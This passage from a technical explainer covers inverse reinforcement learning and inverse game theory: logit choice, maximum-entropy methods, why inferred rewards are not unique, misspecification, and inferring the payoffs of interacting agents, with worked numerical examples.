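uⱼ − uᵢ ≤ λᵢ × (cost of basket j at the prices of purchase i − amount spent on purchase i)

For Ana, the bracket is 9 − 6 = 3 on both days. If both λs are 1, either basket's utility can exceed the other's by up to 3, so we cannot tell from her purchases which basket she likes better. For Ben, the bracket is −3 on both days. Adding his two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

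Ben may have had guests on Monday, or picked up the wrong basket. The theorem assumes that tastes stay the same and that the observer knows what else the shopper could have bought. A single mistake is enough to fail the test, so most methods of inverse modelling allow for some noise.

### The logit choice rule

The *logit choice rule* makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its value. If Q(a) is the value of action a, then

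P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β measures how sensitive the agent is to differences in value. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is very large it almost always takes the best action. With two actions, only β times the gap between their values matters. Machine-learning researchers often call an agent that follows this rule *Boltzmann-rational*.

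Under this rule, some actions are stronger evidence of an agent's reward than others. In the invented merging game, when the other car is clearly going, going is worth 8w − 5 more than yielding, where w is the driver's weight on progress. Suppose β is 1 and an observer sees the driver go, yield, go and go in four such merges. The *likelihood* of a weight is the probability of this sequence given that weight, which is the product of the probabilities of the four actions.

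| Weight w | Probability of going | Likelihood of the four actions | Probability of the weight, if all three were equally likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 0.02 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.050 | 33 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.102 | 67 per cent |

Here the one yield only lowers the estimate, whereas it would contradict the three other actions if we assumed error-free choice. The weight w = 0.76 makes the four actions most likely, because it gives a 0.75 probability of going.

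When actions have later consequences, Q(a) must be the action's long-run value, including the discounted rewards that follow it. The likelihood is still a product of action probabilities, one for each state the agent passed through. It also includes the probabilities of the state changes, but these are the same for every candidate reward, so they don't affect the comparison.

### Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods

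*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, extends the table above to sequential tasks. The observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. For each candidate, the observer solves the forward problem to find the long-run value of every action, uses the logit rule to get the likelihood of the observed actions, and multiplies that likelihood by the prior. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the candidate's updated probability. When there are too many candidates to list, a computer draws a representative sample of them.

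The result is a range of possible rewards, and the observer can average their predictions. In the merging example, averaging over the three weights gives a probability of 0.69 that the driver will go in the next such merge.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) took a different starting point. It modelled drivers' route choices from noisy, imperfect data. Suppose a commuter can take routes of 20, 25 or 30 minutes, and averages 22 minutes over many trips. Many habits would produce this average, such as taking the fastest route 80 per cent of the time and the slowest 20 per cent, or the fastest 60 per cent and the middle one 40 per cent. The maximum-entropy method picks the most spread-out probabilities that give this average, to avoid assuming a pattern without evidence. Each route's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its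 total reward, which is a logit rule over whole routes.

With a reward of −θ for each minute, the method finds θ as follows.

1. Calculate the average of each feature in the observed trips. The only feature here is time, which averages 22 minutes.
2. Start with a guess, such as θ = 0.
3. Solve the forward problem to see how an agent with that reward would behave. At θ = 0 it would take all three routes equally often and average 25 minutes.
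4. Compare the two averages. The predicted trips are too slow, so raise θ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the averages match.

The two averages match at θ = 0.21, when the commuter takes the fastest route 68 per cent of the time, the middle one 24 per cent and the slowest 8 per cent. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this θ also makes the observed trips most likely, because the difference between the averages is the slope of the log-likelihood. A real road network has too many routes to list, so step 3 works through the network junction by junction.

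A commuter can't choose a route based on random delays that haven't happened yet. A later version of the method, *maximum causal entropy*, therefore spreads probability across actions given only what the agent has already seen. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

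### The economists' version

Economists had already built a very similar model, known as *dynamic discrete choice*, which John Rust used in his study of bus engines. In this model the agent makes no mistakes and always takes the action with the highest value. Each action's value includes a random amount, or *shock*, that the agent sees and the observer does not, so the choice looks random only to the observer. For example, a driver who usually goes may yield today because a child is asleep in the back.

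Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the causal version of maximum entropy are the same as far as any observer can tell. In the maximum-entropy model, the agent chooses a probability q(a) for each action, and gets a bonus for spreading them out. In each state it maximises

Σ q(a)Q(a) − Σ q(a) log q(a)

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so Q(a) − log q(a) must be the same for every action. Each q(a) is therefore proportional to exp(Q(a)), which is the logit rule with β = 1. In the economists' model, if the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the probability that action a has the highest total is also exp(Q(a)) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions.

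The two models value the future in the same way too. If r is the reward for the current action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor, both lead to

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′))]

where E is the average over possible next states and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. With shocks of standard size and zero average, the same reward produces the same probabilities for every sequence of states and actions. Behaviour therefore can't reveal whether an agent makes mistakes or has reasons that the observer can't see. With no future to consider, both models reduce to the static logit model that economists use for one-off choices, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out.

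Both fields also need a lot of computation, because the forward problem must be solved again for each candidate reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. Six quantities with ten levels each give a million states. Much of the newer work in both fields replaces exact solutions with approximations, often using neural networks.

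### Why the answer is not unique

If an agent chooses the first of two actions 73 per cent of the time, the logit rule implies that β times the gap in value between them is about 1. The gap could be 1 with a β of 1, or 0.5 with a β of 2. This ambiguity of scale also makes it hard to compare two agents' rewards, but it does not affect predictions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* follows the usual practice of setting the noise level to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

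A less obvious ambiguity comes from *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. Give every state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the agent's total. The second move, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first. Each later move cancels the positive term from the one before, and the last remaining term shrinks towards zero, so the total changes by −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. In any later state s, the long-run value of every action falls by Φ(s), so the logit probabilities also stay the same.

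Suppose a delivery robot goes from a depot through a corridor to a customer's door, and gets a reward of 10 for arriving. With γ = 0.9, the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the corridor has a potential of 5 and everywhere else has a potential of 0, the robot gets 4.5 for entering the corridor and loses 5 on leaving it, so the trip is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9. Everything the robot does in this building therefore fits both a reward for deliveries alone and one that also rewards entering the corridor and penalises leaving it.

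*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward.

The *feasible reward set* contains all the reward functions that are consistent with the observed behaviour under a stated model of choice. It is larger if the observer assumes that the agent never makes mistakes, and it then includes the function that gives 0 for everything, because every behaviour is optimal under that function. Under the logit rule with a known sensitivity, an agent with that function would act completely at random, so an observer who sees anything else can rule it out. Noise can therefore be informative, because an agent makes a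 mistake less often when it would lose more reward.

### Aims or mistakes

So far the observer has known how the agent turns its reward into actions, except for the value of β. People also make systematic mistakes. A driver who often merges into gaps that are too small may value speed highly, or may value safety and misjudge distances.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could infer the reward and the mistakes together. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a *planner*, the process that turns a reward into a policy. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer knows π perfectly, so any remaining uncertainty isn't due to a lack of data.

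Without further assumptions, any reward R fits the observed behaviour π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Scientists would normally prefer the simplest explanation that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd planner-reward pairs are about as simple as any, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair.

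| Planner | Reward | What this would mean for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Always produces π | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing whatever π does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what it does, and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing whatever π does, 0 otherwise | Hates everything it does, and always makes the worst choice |

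Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns a program for any compatible pair into a program for π. A few more instructions turn that into a program for any of the three pairs in the table. The shortest program for each of the three therefore can't be much longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.

We also can't use simplicity to tell a sensible pair from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does the pair with reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The second pair describes someone who wants the opposite of everything the first person wants and always fails to get it, yet its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

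Simplicity favours the absurd pairs only if the sensible pair is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove. Their evidence is that a realistic account of human error has to contain a lot of detail. In an experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person sometimes gives different answers on different occasions. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair takes only one symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language without such shortcuts.

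The opposite pairs make the same prediction in every environment, including new ones, so someone who only wants to predict the driver doesn't need to choose between them. An assistant trying to help the driver needs to choose the right pair, because with the wrong one it would work against everything the driver wants.

Beliefs cause a similar problem. A man who carries an umbrella on a sunny day may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sunshine and like umbrellas. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) model an agent as trying to make some event happen in an environment it believes it is in. They prove that every system with inputs and outputs fits at least one such description, though possibly a trivial one, and say that most systems fit many. Fitting a description in terms of goals and beliefs is therefore weak evidence that a system has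 them.

### Using the wrong model of choice

In practice, researchers pick a model of how the agent makes choices and hope it is accurate enough. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in three common models still allow the reward to be inferred correctly, assuming unlimited data.

| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the best policies right | Errors that still leave the ranking of all policies right |
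|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Logit rule applied to the best achievable long-run values | Any noise that makes the best actions the most frequent ones | A wrong sensitivity β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus, and some others with no simple description | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

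None of the three is robust to an error about how actions change the state or how much the agent discounts the future. Suppose someone is indifferent between one biscuit now and a slice of cake in ten minutes. If she discounts by a factor of 0.9 a minute, the cake must be worth 2.9 biscuits to her. If the factor is 0.95, it is worth only 1.7. Her choice can't show which factor is right, so the observer has to assume one.

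A small error in the discount factor an observer assumes can cause a large error in the inferred reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all policies alike. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward can be 0.5 or more away from the true one, which means that it bears little relation to it. The same applies to errors about the effects of actions.

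Shaping helps to explain this. However large the potential is, it cancels out exactly if the discount factor is right. If the factor is slightly wrong, a small fraction of the potential remains, which can outweigh the real reward when the potential is enormous. Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. An agent that barely cares about the outcome acts almost at random, so a few chance observations can reverse the preferences an observer attributes to it.

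These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of functions might avoid some of these cases, as long as the restricted set still contains the true function. A formula with one weight for progress and danger excludes enormous potentials, but it will be wrong if the driver also cares about something else, such as fuel.

Researchers have several other ways to reduce the ambiguity, and each adds information that the original behaviour does not contain.

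- **Normative assumptions.** Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. For instance, it might assume that a driver who swears after a near miss did not want one.
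- **Better models of choice.** Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models of people who are impatient in the short run or averse to risk. One study they cite found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. Another tried to learn the model of choice from data and met serious practical difficulties.
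- **Several environments.** Watching the same agent in different surroundings can rule out rewards that fit only one of them. This works if the observer knows how the agent chooses. It does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a reward and its opposite fit equally well everywhere.
- **Other data.** The observer can also ask the agent which of two outcomes it prefers. This helps most when the agent has no reason to lie and can answer consistently.

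### Familiar and new conditions

Many of these ambiguities don't matter when predicting an agent in familiar conditions. A driver who has gone ahead in three-quarters of many similar merges will probably go ahead in about three-quarters of the next ones, whichever reward explains the behaviour. In their review, Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitating an agent, where the inferred reward only has to help produce the right behaviour, from learning what the agent wants, where the reward itself has to be right.

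Observing an agent in new conditions can distinguish between explanations that fit its earlier behaviour equally well. Suppose two observers see that driver go in 75 per cent of dry merges when the other car is also going. One assumes a sensitivity of 1 and infers a weight on progress of 0.76, while the other assumes a sensitivity of 2 and infers 0.69. Both explanations match the 75 per cent rate exactly. If rain then doubles the danger of both cars going, the first observer predicts that the driver will go 48 per cent of the time and the second predicts 12 per cent.

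Doubling the sensitivity did not change the predicted behaviour when every reward could be halved to compensate. Here the weights on progress and danger must add up to 1, so the second observer could not halve both and had to change the balance between them. Watching some merges in the rain would identify the weight and sensitivity, since only one combination fits both kinds of weather.

Suppose an observer has recorded the delivery robot's shaped reward as 4.5 for pushing the door between the depot and the corridor. Builders then change the door so that it leads straight back into the depot, and the robot can reach the customer only through a yard. Given its true reward, the robot would ignore the door and cross the yard. An observer relying on the recorded reward would instead predict that it pushes the door forever, earning 4.5 each time for a discounted total of 45. Skalse and Abate's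 2022 paper shows that none of the three standard models can guarantee a reward that gives the right behaviour when the effects of actions change.

Yet predicting behaviour under new conditions is also the main reason to infer a reward. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show directly how buyers would respond to a lower one. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives. In their simulations, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol left most people better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions. These results depend on the estimated preferences and the model of the car market being right, and only a real change in the taxes could test them.

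### When the reward is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows an agent's reward may still be unable to predict the agent's behaviour in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own model of the world. The observer sees the system's decisions, their results and the utility Y (between 0 and 1), but not the system's model.

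Bellot and colleagues call the system *grounded* in an environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. In symbols,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

where V stands for all the observed variables, P_d for their true probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the system's model. Extensive trial and error in the environment might produce such a model.

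Suppose the environment changes. The system is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it would be worse than some alternative under every model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With only two possible decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

Their first theorem covers a change that fixes some variable Z at a value z. Let c be what the system sees before it decides. For each decision d, let m_d be the probability that c and z occur together after that decision, u_d the average utility when they do, and n_d the probability that Z has some other value. The observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

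u_d m_d / (m_d + n_d) > (u_d* m_d* + n_d*) / (m_d* + n_d*)

The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have after the change, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. So the observer can rule out d* only if the worst case for d is better than the best case for d*. Past cases in which Z had another value do not show what would have happened if Z had been z, so they all count as failures in the worst case and as successes in the best case.

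In the paper's medical example, a system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. A blood-pressure variable Z is either 0 or 1, and patients come in five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can tell apart. The system will also treat patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table shows the outcomes under two models of the world, where 1 is a good outcome and 0 is a bad one.

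| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcome with A, B | Z fixed at 1, first model: A, B | Z fixed at 1, second model: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.4, 0.6** | **0.2, 0.8** | **0.8, 0.4** |

Both models fit everything that happens to the usual patients, for whom B is better. When the second drug fixes Z at 1, B is better in the first model, by 0.8 to 0.2, but A is better in the second, by 0.8 to 0.4. The system may have learned either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

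The theorem shows that this holds for the data in general, not only for these two models. This example has no information c, so the formula is simpler. Only types 1 and 4 usually have Z at 1. Among all patients, 40 per cent have Z at 1 and do well with B, and 20 per cent have Z at 1 and do well with A. The 60 per cent whose Z is not 1 could go either way. With Z fixed at 1, B's success rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and A's anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. At worst, B falls short of A by 0.4 and A falls short of B by 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

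The observer would do better if most past patients already had Z at 1. Suppose 95 per cent did, and 80 per cent of all patients given B had Z at 1 and did well, compared with 30 per cent of those given A. B's success rate would then be at least 0.8 and A's at most 0.35, so a grounded system would choose B.

The bounds loosen if the observer knows less. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that pursues a private measure of health instead of the recorded outcome. If the private measure is good at least 90 per cent of the time when the recorded outcome is good, B could fall short of A by up to 0.64, and A could fall short of B by up to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the data place no limit on either gap. The same is true if the system knows that something about Z will change but not what, so no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision.

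Experience in more environments tightens the bounds. If the system had also learned from patients on the second drug, it would know how well each treatment works with Z fixed at 1. An observer with the same data could then predict its choice without knowing anything else about its model.

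## Inferring the rewards of agents that interact

Two colleagues, Dana and Eli, always use messaging app A, although both have app B. An observer wants to know why. The table gives three possible explanations. In each, Dana and Eli have the same payoffs, which depend on the app a person uses and the app the other person uses.

| Explanation | Own reward from A and from B when the other uses A | Own reward from A and from B when the other uses B | Best reply if the other moves to B |
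|---|---|---|---|
| They want to be on the same app (a coordination game) | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | Move to B |
| App A is always better | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | Stay with A |
| Neither cares (constant payoffs) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Either |

Dana and Eli both using A is a Nash equilibrium under all three explanations, so another thousand days of the same behaviour would not help the observer choose between the explanations. But if Eli moves to B, Dana follows him under the first explanation, stays with A under the second, and might do either under the third.

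The observer has learned only that each person gets at least as much from A as from B while the other uses A. This compares two of each person's four payoffs. With ten apps, each person would have 100 payoffs, and the same observations would compare ten of them and leave the other 90 unconstrained.

A single agent's reward is ambiguous too, but this often does no harm until the agent's surroundings change. When agents interact, each is part of the other's surroundings, so a change in one agent's behaviour is enough to expose a wrong explanation. A game can also have several equilibria, so a candidate reward may not give a single prediction to compare with the data. An observer who knew that Dana and Eli were playing the coordination game still could not say in advance whether they would settle on A or B.

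Researchers call the search for payoffs that explain observed strategies *inverse game theory*, or multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning if the game is a Markov game. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* that constant payoffs explain any behaviour. Researchers therefore commonly start with a formula for the payoffs and infer only its parameters. Goktas and colleagues do this with an algorithm that has two competing parts. One picks parameters that make the observed behaviour look rational, and the other looks for a change of strategy that would have given a higher payoff. For a large class of games, the algorithm finds one explanation in polynomial time if it can look up the payoffs of any strategies under any parameters, though many other explanations may exist.

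### Predicting from regret

An observer who only wants to predict the players may not need to settle on one explanation. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) base their predictions on *regret*, how much more a player would have earned by acting differently. Suppose that one day in the coordination game, Dana uses A while Eli uses B. She gets 0 but would have got 1 from B, so her regret is 1.

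Waugh and colleagues assume that a player's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time and fuel, with unknown weights, and that players prefer behaviour with less regret. They require the predicted behaviour to have no more regret than the observed behaviour under every possible set of weights. Otherwise, under some weights, the players would prefer what they actually did to the predicted behaviour.

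Many predictions pass, so Waugh and colleagues choose the most spread-out one, as in the maximum-entropy model of a commuter's routes. The probability of a joint outcome a is then proportional to

exp(−Σ r_f(a))

where f runs over the possible changes of action and r_f(a) is the regret for not having made that change, calculated with weights fitted to the data. An outcome is less likely if it would leave players wishing they had acted differently.

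They first tested the method in a simulation where seven drivers each chose one of four routes home, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after only 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred gave better predictions, but only after about 10,000 observations. The method also gave useful predictions when the researchers added a new road. Its average error was 3.1 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 4.2 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and about 2.7 for a forecaster who knew the true probabilities.

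A second test used data from students who repeatedly decided whether to enter a market, where each entrant's payoff fell as more people entered. When both methods used only the payoffs, the regret method predicted the students' decisions better than logistic regression did. The gap narrowed when Waugh and colleagues gave both methods summaries of earlier rounds, and logistic regression did better when there was little data. The summaries evidently captured much of what the strategic model would have added.

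They also predicted when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. The regret method, which models the interaction between chains, was no better than the others at predicting whether any chain would act in a given quarter. In quarters when at least one did, it was slightly better at predicting which. Its error was 6.3 per cent lower than that of a baseline that ignored all the county's features, compared with 4.1 per cent lower for a method that treated each chain as a lone decision-maker and 1.8 per cent lower for logistic regression.

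### One player at a time

An observer can also infer each agent's reward separately. If Eli's policy stays fixed, he is part of Dana's environment, and the observer can infer her reward with any suitable single-agent method. The observer can then hold Dana's policy fixed and do the same for Eli. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in any Markov game, the observed policies form an approximate equilibrium under the rewards inferred this way. The observer doesn't have to calculate an equilibrium, which can be very slow.

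For games with a single move, Fu and colleagues also prove that if players optimise the inferred rewards against the observed behaviour of the others, the resulting policies are an approximate equilibrium under the true rewards. The proof does not cover most games with several states, because one player's actions in those games affect the situations other players will face.

These guarantees apply to the players whom the observer has watched. Fu and colleagues used the game of chicken to show what can go wrong with other players. In this game, two drivers approach a crossing. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. The researchers gave their method an equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. It inferred that, whatever the other driver does, swerving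 is worth 0.5 more than going straight to the first driver, and going straight is worth 0.5 more than swerving to the second.

These rewards explain the observed behaviour perfectly, but they remove the conflict from the game. If the second driver began to swerve, the first driver would actually go straight, whereas under his inferred reward he would keep swerving.

The same problem can cost an agent money. In another experiment, four simulated bidders competed in an auction where the highest bidder usually won and paid the highest bid. Fu and colleagues inferred the first bidder's reward in two ways. One used a neural network that could represent many reward functions. The other assumed that a winner gets the item's value minus the price, and inferred only the average value. They then lowered the other three bidders' valuations and measured how much the first bidder would earn by following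 each inferred reward.

| How the first bidder chose its bids | Average payoff against the original bidders | Average payoff against bidders with lower valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the game | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Inferred valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Neural-network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Strategy copied from the original auction | 0.208 | 0.386 |

Against new rivals, the neural-network reward did not clearly outperform copying the old strategy, because the results varied so much between runs. Inferring a reward was worthwhile only when the observer already had the right formula for it, which is easy to arrange in a simulation.

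### Feasible rewards and noisy players

An observer can try to describe the whole feasible reward set instead of choosing one reward function per player. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) does this for Markov games and illustrates the difficulty with a stag hunt. In one version, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. An observer sees both hunt stag.

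The feasible set then includes a game in which the hunters get 2 each from hunting stag together and −10 each from hunting hare together. If one hunts hare and the other hunts stag, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets −1. In the true game, a hunter whose partner switches to hare should switch too, but in this game switching would lower that hunter's payoff from −1 to −10.

The set would be smaller if the observer kept only the rewards that explain every equilibrium of the true game. But the observer normally sees only one equilibrium, and even one can be too hard to compute in a large game. Freihaut and Ramponi instead use *entropy regularisation*, which gives each player the same bonus for spreading out its choices that the single-agent maximum-entropy model uses. The result is a *quantal response equilibrium*, a set of policies in which every player responds noisily to the others,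 here by the logit choice rule. How often a player takes an action is then evidence of how good that action is, as with a single agent.

In their stag hunt, one hunter has a sensitivity of 0.5 and hunts stag 78 per cent of the time. The other has a sensitivity of 1 and hunts stag 89 per cent of the time. Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the partner hunts stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the partner hunts hare. Under the logit rule, the log of the odds that a hunter chooses stag equals the hunter's sensitivity times the average advantage of stag. This gives one equation for each hunter:

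0.89x − 0.11y = ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 = 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = ln(0.89/0.11) / 1 = 2.09

The solution is x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, which are the true values. The observer can now predict that a hunter whose partner switches to hare would do better by switching too, even though it has never seen the hunters settle on hare.

The calculation works because the observer knows both sensitivities, the sensitivities differ, and the hunters have the same payoffs. If both sensitivities were 1, the hunters would behave identically and the two equations would be the same. If the payoffs differed, each hunter would provide one equation with two unknowns. In general, the observer recovers only the average reward of each action, given how the other players behave. With ten actions, a player's policy in each state has nine independent numbers, too few to determine a payoff table with 100 entries.

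Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the reward in a zero-sum game can be recovered, up to a constant, if it is the sum of one term for each player's action. This assumption removes much of what makes a game strategic. In a game with a single move, it makes each player's best action independent of what the other does.

Freihaut and Ramponi also write that entropy regularisation makes the equilibrium unique, but the result they cite concerns competitive games. In a coordination game, uniqueness requires enough noise. If both stag hunters have a sensitivity of 1, the only equilibrium has each hunting stag 94 per cent of the time. With a sensitivity of 5, both could hunt stag almost always, or both could hunt it less than 1 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a single equilibrium could predict the wrong one, even with the right payoffs.

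**Zero-sum games.** A two-player zero-sum game always has a unique equilibrium with this kind of noise. One payoff table also describes both players, so each player's behaviour is evidence about the other's payoffs. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features and that the observer knows the players' sensitivity. If the players have m and n actions, their choice frequencies give m + n − 2 linear equations for the weights. Liao and colleagues prove that these equations determine the weights uniquely if and only if d of them are independent. Two players with ten actions each provide 18 equations, so the observer can recover at most 18 weights.

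Sometimes the equations do not determine even one weight. Suppose two people play matching pennies for an unknown stake. Both choose heads half the time whatever the stake is, so we cannot infer it from their choices. If a match on heads pays double, the players no longer choose evenly, and we can infer the stake from how often each chooses heads.

When several sets of weights fit, Liao and colleagues build a confidence set meant to contain them all. They extend the approach to zero-sum Markov games, where the observer also has to estimate how actions change the state.

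**How much data the feasible set requires.** In the work described so far, the observer mostly knows the players' policies exactly. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies how many rounds an observer must watch to estimate the feasible set of a two-player game. An estimate is accurate to within ε if, for every pair of payoff tables in either the true or the estimated set, the other set contains a pair whose corresponding entries differ by at most ε.

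If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, no amount of data can resolve some cases. Suppose the observer has only seen Dana use A. If she never uses B, A is at least as good for her as B. But if she uses B one day in a million, she must be exactly indifferent between them, because a player in exact equilibrium never chooses an inferior action. The two possibilities allow very different payoffs, but the observer would see the same record for thousands of years.

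The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player ever uses has a probability of at least π. Barbara and colleagues prove that the observer may then need a number of rounds on the order of

log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where n is the number of actions per player and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The first term is the time it takes to see every action in use. For example, it takes about 300 rounds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an action with a probability of 0.01. The second term is the further cost of measuring the frequencies accurately.

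The problem is also solvable if the players are only in an approximate equilibrium, where each might gain up to α by switching. The smaller α is, the more data the observer may need. In either case, more data makes the estimate of the set more accurate but does not shrink the set, so all three explanations of Dana and Eli's behaviour would still be in it.

### Different partners and unsettled play

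To shrink the set, the observer needs to see the same agents in more varied situations. One way is to watch them with different partners, which Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use to separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. In their model, the total reward of agent i in a group of n is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ rₖ

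where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, the sum covers the other members' own rewards, and λᵢ is the agent's altruism level. A selfish agent has a level of 0. An agent with a level of 1 cares as much about the others' average reward as about its own, and one with a negative level is willing to pay to make the others worse off.

In a simplified example, Dana's behaviour shows that tidying a shared kitchen is worth 1 to her in total when she shares it with Eli. She might like tidying, or she might be doing it for him. When she shares the kitchen with Farah, tidying is worth only 0.4 to her. If a tidy kitchen is worth 3 to Eli and 1 to Farah, then r + 3λ = 1 and r + λ = 0.4, where r is Dana's own reward from tidying and λ is the weight she gives to the other person's reward. So λ is 0.3 and r is 0.1, which means that Dana tidies mostly for the others' sake.

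A real observer would have to infer Eli's and Farah's rewards at the same time. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this is possible if the observer knows the noise level and sees each agent in two groups that behave differently enough. The observer can then identify the altruism levels exactly and the agents' own rewards up to a constant. One extra agent is enough to form the groups, so a two-player game needs three agents. With only one group, the agents' own rewards would remain ambiguous because of potential-based shaping, even if the observer knew everyone's altruism level.

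They tested two new methods on simulated agents in randomly generated three-player games. Errors were scaled so that random guessing averages 1. Their main method estimated the agents' altruism levels with an error of 0.024 when it had data from four groups, and 0.352 when it had the same amount of data from a single group. Their other method, which explicitly assumes logit-style play, did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040). The simulated agents did play that way, so having a good model of how they choose made up for much of the missing variety in groups.

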